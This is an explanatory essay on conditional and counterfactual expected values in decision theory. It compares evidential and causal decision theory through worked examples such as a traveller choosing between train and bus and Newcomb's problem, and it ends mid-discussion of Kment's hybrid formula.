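# Conditional and Counterfactual Expected Values Before and After a Decision

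## What are conditional and counterfactual expected values?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. In most versions, each option has a numerical expected value, and the agent should choose an option with the highest one. Philosophers have proposed two kinds of expected value. The conditional expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent takes the action. The counterfactual expected value of an action is the value to expect if the agent took it, or had taken it, whatever the agent actually does.

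Judging by their names, one might think that conditional expected values belong before a decision and counterfactual ones after it. Someone choosing between actions asks what to expect given each one, and after the choice may ask what would have happened under the alternative. These may be the same judgement under different names, or they may be two kinds of judgement, either of which a person can make before or after the choice.

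Ordinary grammar gives some support to the idea of a single judgement. An indicative conditional is a sentence such as "If I take the train, I will be on time". A subjunctive conditional is a sentence such as "If I took the train, I would be on time" or "If I had taken it, I would have been on time". *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives the example of a bet that a coin will land heads. Before the toss, you can say "I will win if the coin lands heads". After it lands tails, you can say "I would have won if it had landed heads". The second sentence looks much like the first moved into the past.

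### Expected value, credence and conditional probability

An expected value is an average weighted by probability. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 90, even though it never pays 90. The probabilities used in decisions are usually credences, which are a person's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A chance, by contrast, is the objective probability of an event at a given time. A fair coin has a chance of one half of landing heads even if everyone believes it has two heads.

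A traveller has an appointment across town. Being on time is worth 100 to her and being late is worth nothing. The train costs 10 and the bus costs 2, in the same units. She thinks the train will get her there on time with probability 0.9 and the bus with probability 0.6.

Those two figures are conditional probabilities, and probability theory defines them by a ratio. The probability of a state S given an action A is

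P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Suppose the traveller has not decided and gives a credence of 0.5 to taking the train and 0.5 to taking the bus. If her credence in taking the train and arriving on time is 0.45, then her credence in arriving on time given that she takes the train is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. If her credence in taking the bus and arriving on time is 0.3, then her credence in arriving on time given that she takes the bus is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

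She would be wrong to ignore the condition and use her overall credence in being on time, which is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. The train would then have an expected value of 65 and the bus 73, because the bus is cheaper whether or not she is late. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study, but he overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco traces the formula with overall probabilities to the statistician Leonard Savage, and adds that Savage warned against using it where the states depend on the act.

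Richard Jeffrey's formula, which uses conditional probabilities, avoids the error. It gives the conditional expected value V of an action A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum is over the states S, possible ways things could be, exactly one of which is true. The utility u(A, S) is how much doing A is worth to the agent when S holds.

### Two ways of supposing something

To work out P(S | A), a person supposes that A is true and sees what follows, but people suppose things in more than one way. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, distinguished evidential from interventional supposition. In evidential supposition, a person treats the supposition as a newly learned fact. For example, someone planning her finances might suppose that she will not have enough money for the rent at the end of the month. She keeps her other beliefs about how things are, and does not imagine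 a large inheritance that would cover the rent.

Interventional supposition treats the supposed event as if something outside the situation had caused it, and leaves beliefs about its causes unchanged. For example, a person who knows it did not rain yesterday can suppose that it did, to work out how she would have spent the day. She may then have to set aside other things she knows, such as that she went walking in the mountains.

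Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) give a numerical example of the difference in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*. Alice works in an office where the probability of a fire is 0.5%. The alarm goes off in 98% of fires, and with a probability of 15% when there is no fire. An alarm is some evidence of fire, so if Alice supposes evidentially that the alarm goes off, her credence in a fire rises to about 3.2%. This is the probability of a fire with an alarm (0.0049) divided by the probability of an alarm from any cause (0.154). Gebharter and colleagues model interventional supposition by cutting the causal link from fire to alarm and then switching the alarm on, which leaves her credence in a fire at 0.5%. Her credence that people will evacuate the building is 98% either way. In this example, the kind of supposition affects what Alice should think about the alarm's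 causes but not about its effects.

The counterfactual expected value U has the same form as V, with interventional supposition supplying the weights:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A, S)

*Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams, 2014) sets the two formulas side by side this way so that they differ only in the kind of supposition. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expected value. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest counterfactual expected value, where "if A were done" is read causally. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes the long debate between the two camps as a disagreement about which kind of supposition matters when one evaluates options in advance.

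The choice of formula can matter in practice because an action may be a sign of something without causing it. In an example Fusco uses, people who see a therapist are more likely to be anxious than people who do not. Someone who applies V with those correlations treats the visit as evidence of anxiety and values it less. U does not lower the visit's value in this way, because seeing a therapist does not make anyone anxious. The most famous case of this type is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

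The weight in V is standardly defined as the ratio above, but there is no agreed definition of the weight in U. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its classic statements, took it to be the agent's credence in the subjunctive conditional "if I did A, S would hold". Elstein and Williams instead average the values that the chance of S given A might have, weighting each by the agent's credence in it. If the traveller is sure that the bus has either a 0.5 or a 0.7 chance of getting her there on time, and thinks the two equally likely, her weight is 0.6.

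### One journey at three moments

We can distinguish three moments, adapted from Bradley's example of an onlooker following an investor's decision. At t0 the agent is deliberating. At t1 she has chosen but does not know what the outcome will be. At t2 she receives news of the outcome.

At t0 the traveller can calculate the expected value of both options. For each option, she subtracts the fare from the value of arriving on time and from the value of arriving late, multiplies each result by its probability, and adds the two.

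| Action | On time | Late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81 | 0.1 × (0 − 10) = −1 | 80 |
| Bus | 0.6 × (100 − 2) = 58.8 | 0.4 × (0 − 2) = −0.8 | 58 |

These are the values of V, and also of U, assuming that her choice of vehicle affects her punctuality only through how fast it gets her there. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, states the general rule that EDT and CDT agree as long as evidence for good outcomes tracks causal relationships. That condition would fail if the traveller had a knack, which she could not explain, for picking the bus on mornings when the roads are clear. Picking it would then be evidence of clear roads but would not cause them, so the bus would have a higher V than U. In the original story she has no such knack, and EDT and CDT both recommend the train, by a margin of 22.

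At t1 she is sitting on the train, and she cannot work out what the bus is worth now by simply applying the formula for V again. She is certain that she did not take the bus, so P(bus) is zero, and the ratio that defines her conditional probabilities would require dividing by zero. Some theories of probability allow conditional probabilities even then, but it is doubtful that a fresh evidential supposition would give her what she wants. Elstein and Williams show why with an example about Richard Nixon. If we suppose that Nixon did in fact press the nuclear button, alone in his office in the 1970s, we have to conclude that a failsafe worked or that he called off the launch in time, since everyone knows that no nuclear war took place. If we suppose instead that he *had* pressed it, the natural conclusion is devastation. Under evidential supposition we keep what we now know about how things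 turned out, and that is usually the knowledge we want to set aside when asking what would have happened.

The traveller can still assign the bus two other values. Its past conditional expected value is the conditional expected value it had for her just before the choice, which was 58 and does not change afterwards. Its counterfactual expected value is found by supposing interventionally that she had taken it. She has heard nothing new about the buses, so the weight on being on time is still 0.6 and this value is also 58.

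The past conditional expected value and the counterfactual expected value are different quantities, even though they match at t1. The past conditional expected value is fixed by how the bus looked at t0, while the counterfactual expected value is an estimate that the traveller may have reason to revise at t2 if she hears how the buses ran. Their match at t1 might be particular to this example, as is the match between V and U at t0, which occurs because the example has no misleading correlation.

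### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Writers on this subject use the word "counterfactual" in at least three ways, and slide between them easily.

Literally, "counterfactual" means contrary to known fact. In this sense, the bus journey is counterfactual from t1 onwards, when the traveller knows she did not take the bus. Bradley uses the term similarly, reserving it for subjunctive conditionals about the past. In his view, these are the only subjunctives that normally convey that the speaker thinks the "if" clause is false.

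Many philosophers use the word "counterfactual" for any conditional with subjunctive grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals adopts this convention and warns that such a sentence need not be contrary to fact. For example, a doctor might say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now. The doctor may be offering this subjunctive remark as a reason to think that Jones did swallow arsenic.

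In decision theory, "counterfactual" often means instead that one evaluates a possibility by interventional supposition. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of CDT relied on counterfactuals in roughly this sense, or at least accepted a formulation that did. He quotes one of them, James Joyce, for whom evaluating an act means asking "what would happen were it to be done". Joyce's question is about an act still under consideration, so it applies equally to the option the agent will take and the one she will turn down.

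The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show which supposition a speaker has in mind. Gebharter and colleagues mention a remark about a king whose castle flies a flag when he is there, that if the flag had been flying, he would have been at home. The remark is subjunctive, but the flag is evidence of where the King is, and raising it would not bring him home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related observation of Dorothy Edgington's with an FBI director who had narrowed the suspects in the Kennedy assassination to Oswald and another man, Jones. Explaining later why she had brought Jones in, she says that if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones. This is true when read as a claim about the evidence at the time, but false when read as a claim about what Jones would have done, since he had no part in the killing and would not have taken Oswald's place.

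The traveller's remark "If I had taken the bus, I would probably have been on time" can be read in the same two ways. She may be reporting the credence that went into her earlier conditional expected value for the bus, or she may now be making an interventional judgement about the bus.

Much of the dispute over whether an option becomes counterfactual only when it is rejected depends on which of these meanings is used. If "counterfactual" means contrary to known fact, the bus is not counterfactual at t0 but becomes so at t1, and there is little to argue about. If the word refers to grammar, the answer depends on how the traveller phrases her thoughts, and she can say "If I took the bus, I would save 8" while both options are open. If it refers to interventional supposition, the date of the choice is irrelevant, and EDT and CDT differ on whether an agent who is still deliberating ought to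 suppose her options in that way.

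## Is an option already counterfactual while one is deciding?

If "counterfactual" means contrary to known fact, a person who is still choosing seems to need only a conditional prediction about each option, not a counterfactual one.

Readers argued about this question in the comments on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post uses "counterfactual" for any question about what a system would do if we did X. One commenter argued that no theory of agents can avoid such questions, and gave the example of parents who are going to pay a ransom because a kidnapper has threatened to shoot their child if they don't. To reach that decision, the parents need beliefs about what would happen if they refused. The kidnapper also had to think about both courses of action before taking the child. In game theory,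 the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, threats often matter because of what would happen at a point the players never reach.

Another commenter objected that these are only possible futures. While the parents deliberate, paying and refusing both lie in the future, and future possibilities are never counterfactual. The defender of counterfactuals replied that the parents and the kidnapper are made of atoms and that the theory treats them as deterministic. They will take only one of their "possible" actions, so the others are already counterfactual. The objector was not persuaded, because the agent does not know the future, whether or not it is settled, and people can assign probabilities to unknown events in the past as well as in the future. The reasoning the objector found useless was to start from a known fact and ask what would have happened if it had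 been otherwise, all else being equal.

The two commenters can both be right about the parents, because refusing is contrary to what will happen but not to anything the parents know. The reply does not depend on determinism, since the parents will take only one course even in a chancy world, although some philosophers deny that there is a fact about which one until they take it. Either way, the parents do not know which option is counterfactual until they have decided, so they have to evaluate both by the same method.

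Topper (2020) used determinism in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* to argue that the question before a decision is the same as the question after it. Topper treats a decision procedure as a mathematical function f that takes a description x of the problem and returns an action. A good procedure returns the same action whenever it receives the same problem, even if the world contains chance. If tossing a coin is best, it returns "toss a coin" every time.

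Suppose the best action is b. Then f(x) = b, and a different output was never possible, but the agent has to consider what would happen if f(x) were c to discover that b is best. Before deciding, the agent asks "What will happen if I choose c?", and afterwards "What would have happened if I had chosen c?" For Topper, both are ways of asking "What if f(x) = c?"

The two questions have the same answer only if x stays the same, and a traveller who has since heard how the buses ran must decide whether to include that news in x. The argument also doesn't provide a method for finding the answer. Topper describes EDT, CDT and functional decision theory as different ways of building a hypothetical world in which f(x) = c. EDT revises everything correlated with the action, CDT changes as little as possible, and functional decision theory has an agent choose as if setting the output of its decision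 procedure wherever that procedure runs. All three use counterfactuals in Topper's sense, so calling an option counterfactual doesn't settle how to evaluate it.

### "If I do" and "if I were to do"

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about grammar. Gibbard and Harper held that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. They put the answers in the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen" and called such propositions counterfactuals. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, describes this view as widely held and also finds it in the work of the game theorist Robert Aumann, for whom making a decision requires asking what would happen if one did something different from what one actually does.

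Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that people deliberate with indicative conditionals, such as "If the house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby". He grouped the "were" form, "If the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby", with the indicatives rather than with past subjunctives like "If the house had not been painted".

His case depends on a difference between the past and the future. Morton (2004), in *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, observes that indicative and subjunctive conditionals clearly differ when they are about the past. "If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is true, because somebody wrote the play. "If Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is hard to believe. Such pairs are much harder to find for the future. In DeRose's example, a speaker says that Eve will sin if he puts her in a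 certain situation, but that she wouldn't sin if he were to put her in it. The speaker seems to contradict himself.

*DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*, which criticizes DeRose, accepts this observation and offers an explanation. We think of the past as fixed, so we can suppose either that something was part of it or that it had gone differently. But we think of the future as open, so supposing that Eve will be in the situation does not conflict with anything we regard as settled. This blurs the line between factual and counterfactual suppositions about the future.

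According to DeRose, the "were" form draws attention to the possibility that the "if" clause is or will be false. A traveller who says "If I were to take the bus, I would save 8" may be leaning towards the train. Bonanno agrees, and suggests that such a speaker has often decided, tentatively or firmly, against the option. A listener therefore learns something about how likely the traveller is to take the bus, but nothing new about how the bus journey would go. The traveller's credence in arriving on time if she takes the bus can remain 0.6.

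DeRose gave the "were" form another function, marking a conditional as resting on the right kind of grounds for use in deliberation. In 2012, David Barnett asked readers to compare their confidence that they *will* become better people if they read his paper with their confidence that they *would* become better people if they were to read it. He asked whether the two differ, and whether rationality requires readers to decide on the basis of one and not the other. Barnett argued that DeRose had answered both questions wrongly.

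In his reply, DeRose (2012) said that on the best reading of his theory, the two forms have different literal contents, and that this difference matters to how they work in deliberation. He also defended his classification of conditionals about the future. Barnett had complained that DeRose made these sentences implausibly hard to understand by using the concept of deliberation to explain what they mean. A child can presumably understand the remark about the house without that concept. DeRose also rejected this charge. If he is right about the literal contents, a listener can learn about a speaker's grounds as well as her leanings from her choice between "will" and "would", and some of those grounds may be bad ones to act on.

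### True conditionals that give bad advice

Gibbard used a story about a riverboat poker game to show how indicative conditionals can conflict even when each is well supported. DeRose adapted it, and Bonanno simplified it to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Pete and Gus each draw one card and look only at their own. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play. If he plays, he doubles his winnings with the higher card and loses everything with the lower one.

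An onlooker called Zack sees that Gus has the 2. Pete must therefore have the 1 or the 3, and either way he can tell whether he would win. Zack is certain that Pete would not play a card he knew to be lower, so he writes down "If Pete plays he will win". Another onlooker, Jack, has seen both cards and knows that Pete has the 1, so he writes "If Pete plays he will lose".

Neither man has made a mistake. Gibbard took the example to show that indicative conditionals do not have truth values, because the two notes seem to contradict each other and there is no reason to call either one false. Karolina Krzyżanowska, Sylvia Wenmackers and Igor Douven replied that both notes are true, each relative to what its writer knows. But only Jack's note would help Pete, who would lose his $1,000 if he followed Zack's.

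We can suppose that Zack thinks Pete is equally likely to have the 1 or the 3. Given that Pete plays, Zack is certain that Pete has the 3, so the conditional expected value of playing is $2,000. If Zack instead supposes interventionally that Pete plays, his credences about the cards do not change, and the counterfactual expected value is 0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,000. The two values therefore differ even before Pete has chosen.

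DeRose's explanation was that Zack's note rests on backtracking grounds, which DeRose barred from deliberation. To backtrack is to suppose an act, revise one's beliefs about what led to it, and then reason forward from the revised beliefs. In another of DeRose's examples, Sophie is choosing between a seminary and the army. She knows that choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that almost always kills people before they are 40. She can therefore accept "If I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40". Although she does not want to die young, this conditional gives her no good reason to avoid the seminary, because her choice won't affect whether she has the condition.

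If backtracking is barred in this way, someone who deliberates in indicatives gets the same advice about Sophie as someone who uses Gibbard and Harper's subjunctives. But backtracking may not always be a fault. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* appeals to a case of Andy Egan's in which Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks that Paul should not press it. The natural reason is that if Paul presses it, he must have been a psychopath all along and will die, which is the same kind of backtracking as in Sophie's case.

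The critic also doubts that "were" reliably marks a conditional as not backtracking, and cites a story by David Lewis. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. If Jim were to ask Jack for help later today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and so Jack would help him. This conditional backtracks, but the "were" sounds natural. DeRose allowed such uses when the speaker makes the backtracking explicit, but the critic cannot see how to reconcile this with DeRose's account of what the "were" form is for.

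The critic suggests replacing the ban on backtracking with the rule that a conditional is useless to a deliberator if she can accept it only as long as she does not rely on it. Zack's note is an example. It is reliable because Pete decides by looking at his card, and would stop being reliable if Pete decided to play because of the note.

Krzyżanowska (2018), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, traced the problem to inference to the best explanation. Bob sees his friend Charlie at a Maserati dealership and concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have enough money for a 5-star hotel, because wealth would best explain the purchase. But Charlie is short of money, and he would be foolish to buy the car in order to become rich. "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" is useful to him, because it describes a consequence of buying one. Both conditionals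 are indicative and have the same "if" clause. Someone deciding whether to do something wants to know what it will bring about, and an explanation of why she did it does not help.

Krzyżanowska adds that useful conditionals need not be causal. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is good advice for a family, though buying the dog does not make it friendly. Interventional supposition can handle this example if the family's act is choosing one dog over another, since the dog they bring home was already friendly.

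Krzyżanowska's counterexamples to DeRose are weaker than her diagnosis. She says that backtracking can be harmless, since someone who advises Malcolm to study law if he wants a well-paid job has reasoned backwards from the job to the degree. But this is a search for means to an end, and DeRose barred revising one's beliefs about the causes of an act one is considering. She also describes a friend telling Felix that if he wears a certain purple suede jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything. She regards this as useless advice that involves no backtracking. However, the friend is inferring that Felix has become more confident, and confidence is plausibly part of what would cause him to put the jacket on.

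### Deliberating with material conditionals

Bonanno thinks deliberation requires only the material conditional, the simplest conditional in logic. In this sense, "if a, then x" means "either not a, or x". It is true whenever a is false, which makes it look like a poor guide to choice. For example, because the traveller will not take the bus, it is true that if she takes it, she will arrive by helicopter.

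Bonanno avoids the problem by looking at what the agent believes while every option is still open. Bob (not Charlie's friend) is in a hotel bathroom in Italy and wants a hot shower. The right-hand tap is marked "c", which he wrongly takes to mean "cold" (it stands for *caldo*, "hot"), so he expects hot water from the left. He considers two situations possible: he turns the left tap and gets hot water, or he turns the right tap and gets cold. "If I turn the left tap, I will get hot water" is true in both, in the second because he does not turn the left tap. "If I turn the left tap, I will get cold water" is false in the first. Bob therefore believes the first conditional but not the second.

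This would not work if Bob were already certain that he would turn the left tap. He would then consider only one situation possible, and since he does not turn the right tap in it, "If I turn the right tap, I will get hot water" and "If I turn the right tap, I will get cold water" would both be true. Bonanno therefore assumes that a deliberating agent regards every available action as one she might take. This assumption no longer holds after the choice, when Bonanno treats "If I were to open the other tap" as a restatement of the earlier belief.

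Bonanno's probabilistic version also assumes that an agent's credences about her surroundings are the same whichever action she supposes she takes. For example, say the traveller's bus will be on time if the roads are clear and late if they are not, and her credence in clear roads is 0.6. Bonanno requires this credence to be 0.6 both given that she takes the bus and given that she takes the train. The bus then has its usual value of 58. The assumption excludes cases where she has a knack for picking the bus on clear mornings, because the two credences would then differ. In Newcomb's problem, it also rules out the belief that one's choice is a sign of what the predictor has done. This assumption, rather than the material conditional, keeps misleading correlations out of the calculation.

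Bonanno defends the restriction with an extended version of Paul's story. Paul is sure that he is not a psychopath and is inclined to press the button. A friend tells him about a study in which everyone who turned out to be a psychopath had firmly denied it beforehand, along with a fraction q of everyone else. If p is the proportion of psychopaths among the people tested, then the probability that someone who firmly denies being a psychopath is one is

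p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

With p and q both at 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. Paul gets scared and decides not to press the button. His friend then adds that all of the psychopaths in the study pressed a similar but fake button, while some of the others did not. Now Paul's decision not to press is evidence that he is not a psychopath and that pressing is therefore safe. Bonanno concludes that a theory of deliberation should not let agents treat their own beliefs or actions as evidence.

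A defender of EDT can resist this conclusion. Paul keeps changing his mind because he evaluates pressing using the good news that comes with *not* pressing. EDT evaluates each action on the assumption that he performs it. If he presses, he may well be a psychopath, and if he does not press, he is not one and survives. If he fears death enough, both comparisons with the study's figures favor not pressing, and he has no reason to change his mind again.

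### What changes the calculation

The traveller's figure of 58 for the bus is the same whether she calls the bus journey a possible future or a counterfactual, and whether she thinks "I will" or "I would". Even CDT does not require subjunctives. Cantwell (2013), in *Conditionals in causal decision theory*, argued that it can be based on indicative conditionals if we interpret them using a branching structure of possible futures. An agent could therefore accept CDT and still deliberate entirely in the indicative, as DeRose recommends.

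The figure can depend on whether she treats her choice as evidence about things it does not affect, such as the state of the roads. Zack's two values for playing differed by $1,000 for this reason.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for artificial agents, has proposed a test based on the calculation rather than the wording. A value is counterfactual if it is still well defined for an action that the agent knows it will not take. The conditional expected value V fails this test if its weights are the standard ratios, which are undefined for an action with probability zero. The counterfactual expected value U passes, because the traveller can suppose an intervention that she is certain will not happen.

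By this test, U is counterfactual at both t0 and t1, even though the traveller might still take the bus at t0. V is not counterfactual at either time. Bonanno's values are arguably counterfactual too, despite their indicative wording. Calculating them requires the probability of each state of the surroundings and the outcome of each action in that state, but not the probability of the action, so one could do the same calculation for an action that the agent had ruled out.

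Demski uses counterfactuals because an agent may know it won't take some action and still need a value for that action in order to choose properly. This differs from the usual reason for adopting CDT, which is that causal counterfactuals are supposed to give better advice. He expects the right values to match those of EDT almost all of the time, although he does not think they should respond to all the same reasoning.

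A value can also pass Demski's test without being causal. Under a theory that doesn't define conditional probability as a ratio, the traveller could still give the bus a conditional expected value after ruling it out. If she were good at picking clear mornings, that value could still reflect the evidence that taking the bus gives of clear roads.

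## Do the two values ever recommend different actions?

They can, as in the case of the traveller with a knack for picking the bus on clear mornings. Suppose her bus is on time exactly when the roads are clear, and her credence in clear roads is 0.6, rising to 0.9 given that she picks the bus. The conditional expected value of the bus is then 0.9 × 98 − 0.1 × 2 = 88, but its counterfactual expected value is still 58. The train is worth 80 by either measure, so EDT recommends the bus by a margin of 8, and CDT recommends the train by a margin of 22.

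To see where such gaps come from, let K be a complete description of the things that matter to the outcome but that the act does not affect, such as the state of the roads. For simplicity, suppose that the act and K together settle the outcome. Interventional supposition leaves an agent's credences about K as they were. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats this as the key feature of imaging, a standard mathematical model of interventional supposition. Evidential supposition replaces P(K) with P(K | A). The two values are therefore

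U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

and the gap between them is

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] × u(A, K).

If the act is not evidence about K, then P(K | A) equals P(K) for every K, and V equals U. So V and U differ only when the act is evidence about something it does not cause. Such evidence makes them differ unless it does not affect how good the outcome is likely to be. For example, if the traveller mostly takes the bus on Tuesdays, but the buses run equally well every day, V and U stay equal. Even when V and U differ, they may recommend the same act. If the traveller's knack were weaker and raised her credence in clear roads only to 0.7, the bus would have a V of 68, and EDT would agree with CDT that she should take the train.

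Whether an event is evidence can depend on how it comes about. Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, describes two coins from the same factory. Either both have a 0.9 chance of landing heads or both have a 0.1 chance, and the agent thinks these equally likely. If she tosses the first coin and it lands heads, her credence that the second will land heads should rise to (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82, because the first result is evidence about the shared bias. If she places the first coin heads up by hand, she learns nothing about the bias, and her credence should stay at 0.5.

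### Newcomb's problem before the choice

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent's choice is evidence about far more money than it can cause her to gain. She can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box, so her choice now cannot affect what is inside.

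Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works through a version in which the agent is 99% confident that the prediction was correct, whichever option she supposes herself to take. Each dollar is worth the same to her. The conditional expected values are

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

For the counterfactual expected values, we need her credence q that the opaque box is full. Since her choice does not affect the contents, q is the same under both interventional suppositions:

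U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

| Credence that the box is full | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing by a margin of $979,000, and CDT recommends two-boxing by a margin of $1,000. The size of U depends on how likely she thinks she is to one-box, because that affects how likely she thinks the predictor is to have filled the box. The $1,000 margin is the same however likely she thinks she is to one-box.

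The disagreement arises even if the predictor does only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability r, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever r × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is true for any r above 0.5005.

### Newcomb's problem after the choice

Suppose the agent takes both boxes. At t1 she has not yet opened the opaque one, but she knows the predictor probably foresaw her choice, so her credence that it is full is 0.01. One-boxing now has a counterfactual expected value of $10,000, but its past conditional expected value is still $990,000. At t2 she opens the box and finds it empty. She says one-boxing would have paid nothing, because she would have taken an empty box.

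If she had one-boxed instead, the gap would have been the same size in the other direction. At t0, two-boxing had a conditional expected value of $11,000. At t1, she would be 99% confident that the box in her hands was full, so two-boxing would have a counterfactual expected value of $991,000. The table shows what she would say at t2 in each case.

| What she took | What she finds | What she receives | What the other choice would have paid |
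|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Opaque box empty | $1,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Opaque box full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

When the original traveller sat on the train at t1, the past conditional and counterfactual expected values of the bus were both 58. They matched because, in her story, her choice gave her no evidence about the roads. The two-boxer's values for one-boxing differ by $980,000 when all she has learned is what she chose, so we can't expect the two values to match in general.

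One might object that the two-boxer is wrong about what would have happened, because if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. This is a backtracking conditional, and *Two-boxing is irrational* notes that English often permits them. In its example, a man known to insist on eight hours of sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8am. He could truly say that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. But Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that the conditionals in U do not backtrack. This makes it clear what U measures, but leaves open whether an agent should maximize it.

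### Arguments for one box and for two

Two-boxers appeal to dominance. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the agent cannot change its contents. Kment describes a related argument that some people find even more convincing. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes either way. It seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of oneself, so she should take both boxes now.

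Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* makes the same point with a friend who can see inside the opaque box. The agent knows without asking that this friend would say two-boxing leaves her richer, whatever the box contains. Carlsmith finds the pull toward two-boxing stronger if the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who was right only 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic. EDT still recommends that his descendant leave the $1,000, since one-boxing has a V of $800,000 and two-boxing a V of $201,000.

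One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer if they are so rational. The usual answer is that the predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly. One-boxers nearly always take $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while two-boxers nearly always take $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. A two-boxer may well wish she had turned herself into a one-boxer before the prediction. But that would have been a different act, and CDT could have recommended it because it would have affected what went into the box. Carlsmith adds that if a predictor paid people to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief even though it is false.

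Carlsmith nevertheless rejects CDT, because of a case in which no one is rewarding irrationality. Someone makes a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system and puts the original and the copy in identical situations, far apart. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. If the original is 99% confident that its copy will take the $1,000, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for sending the money and $11,000 for taking the $1,000. But the two systems are certain to make the same choice, so if the original sends the money, it should expect to receive $1,000,000 rather than $10,000.

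A defender of CDT can accept that U is a poor forecast. A two-boxer who is almost sure that the box is empty gives one-boxing a U of $10,000, although she would expect about $1,000,000 if she learned that she had one-boxed. CDT relies only on the comparison between options, and two-boxing's $1,000 advantage is correct if the contents are the same either way. But the copies will certainly act alike, so it is impossible for one system to send the money while the other keeps it. Holding the copy's choice fixed while varying the original's therefore seems harder to justify than holding the contents of a box fixed.

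Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% favored two-boxing and 21% favored one-boxing, with most of the rest choosing "other".

### Kment's hybrid

Kment thinks the right value depends on whether facts outside the agent's influence, such as the past and the laws of nature, already determine what she will do. He wants a theory that recommends two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem but avoids CDT's bad advice about Arif Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws.

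Kment starts from the principle that a deliberating agent should hold fixed any fact that she is certain her decision does not affect. CDT sometimes violates this principle. If the past and the laws together guarantee that she will two-box, no possible world contains the same past, the same laws and her one-boxing. On a standard account of counterfactuals, CDT then evaluates one-boxing in a world where a small miracle breaks the actual laws and lets her do it. Kment instead evaluates an act only over the cases in which the unaffected facts leave it possible.

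Let D be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does A, and let C be the claim that those facts leave A possible. Kment shows that the value of A is then

P(D | C) × V(A, given D) + P(not D | C) × U(A, given not D).

The proof considers D and its negation separately. If D is true, the unaffected facts leave A possible only if they guarantee it, so supposing that A is possible amounts to supposing that she does A. This evidential supposition gives V. If D is false, A is possible anyway, so supposing that it is possible adds no information, and the value is U. The formula averages the two results, weighted by her credences in D and its negation given that A is possible.

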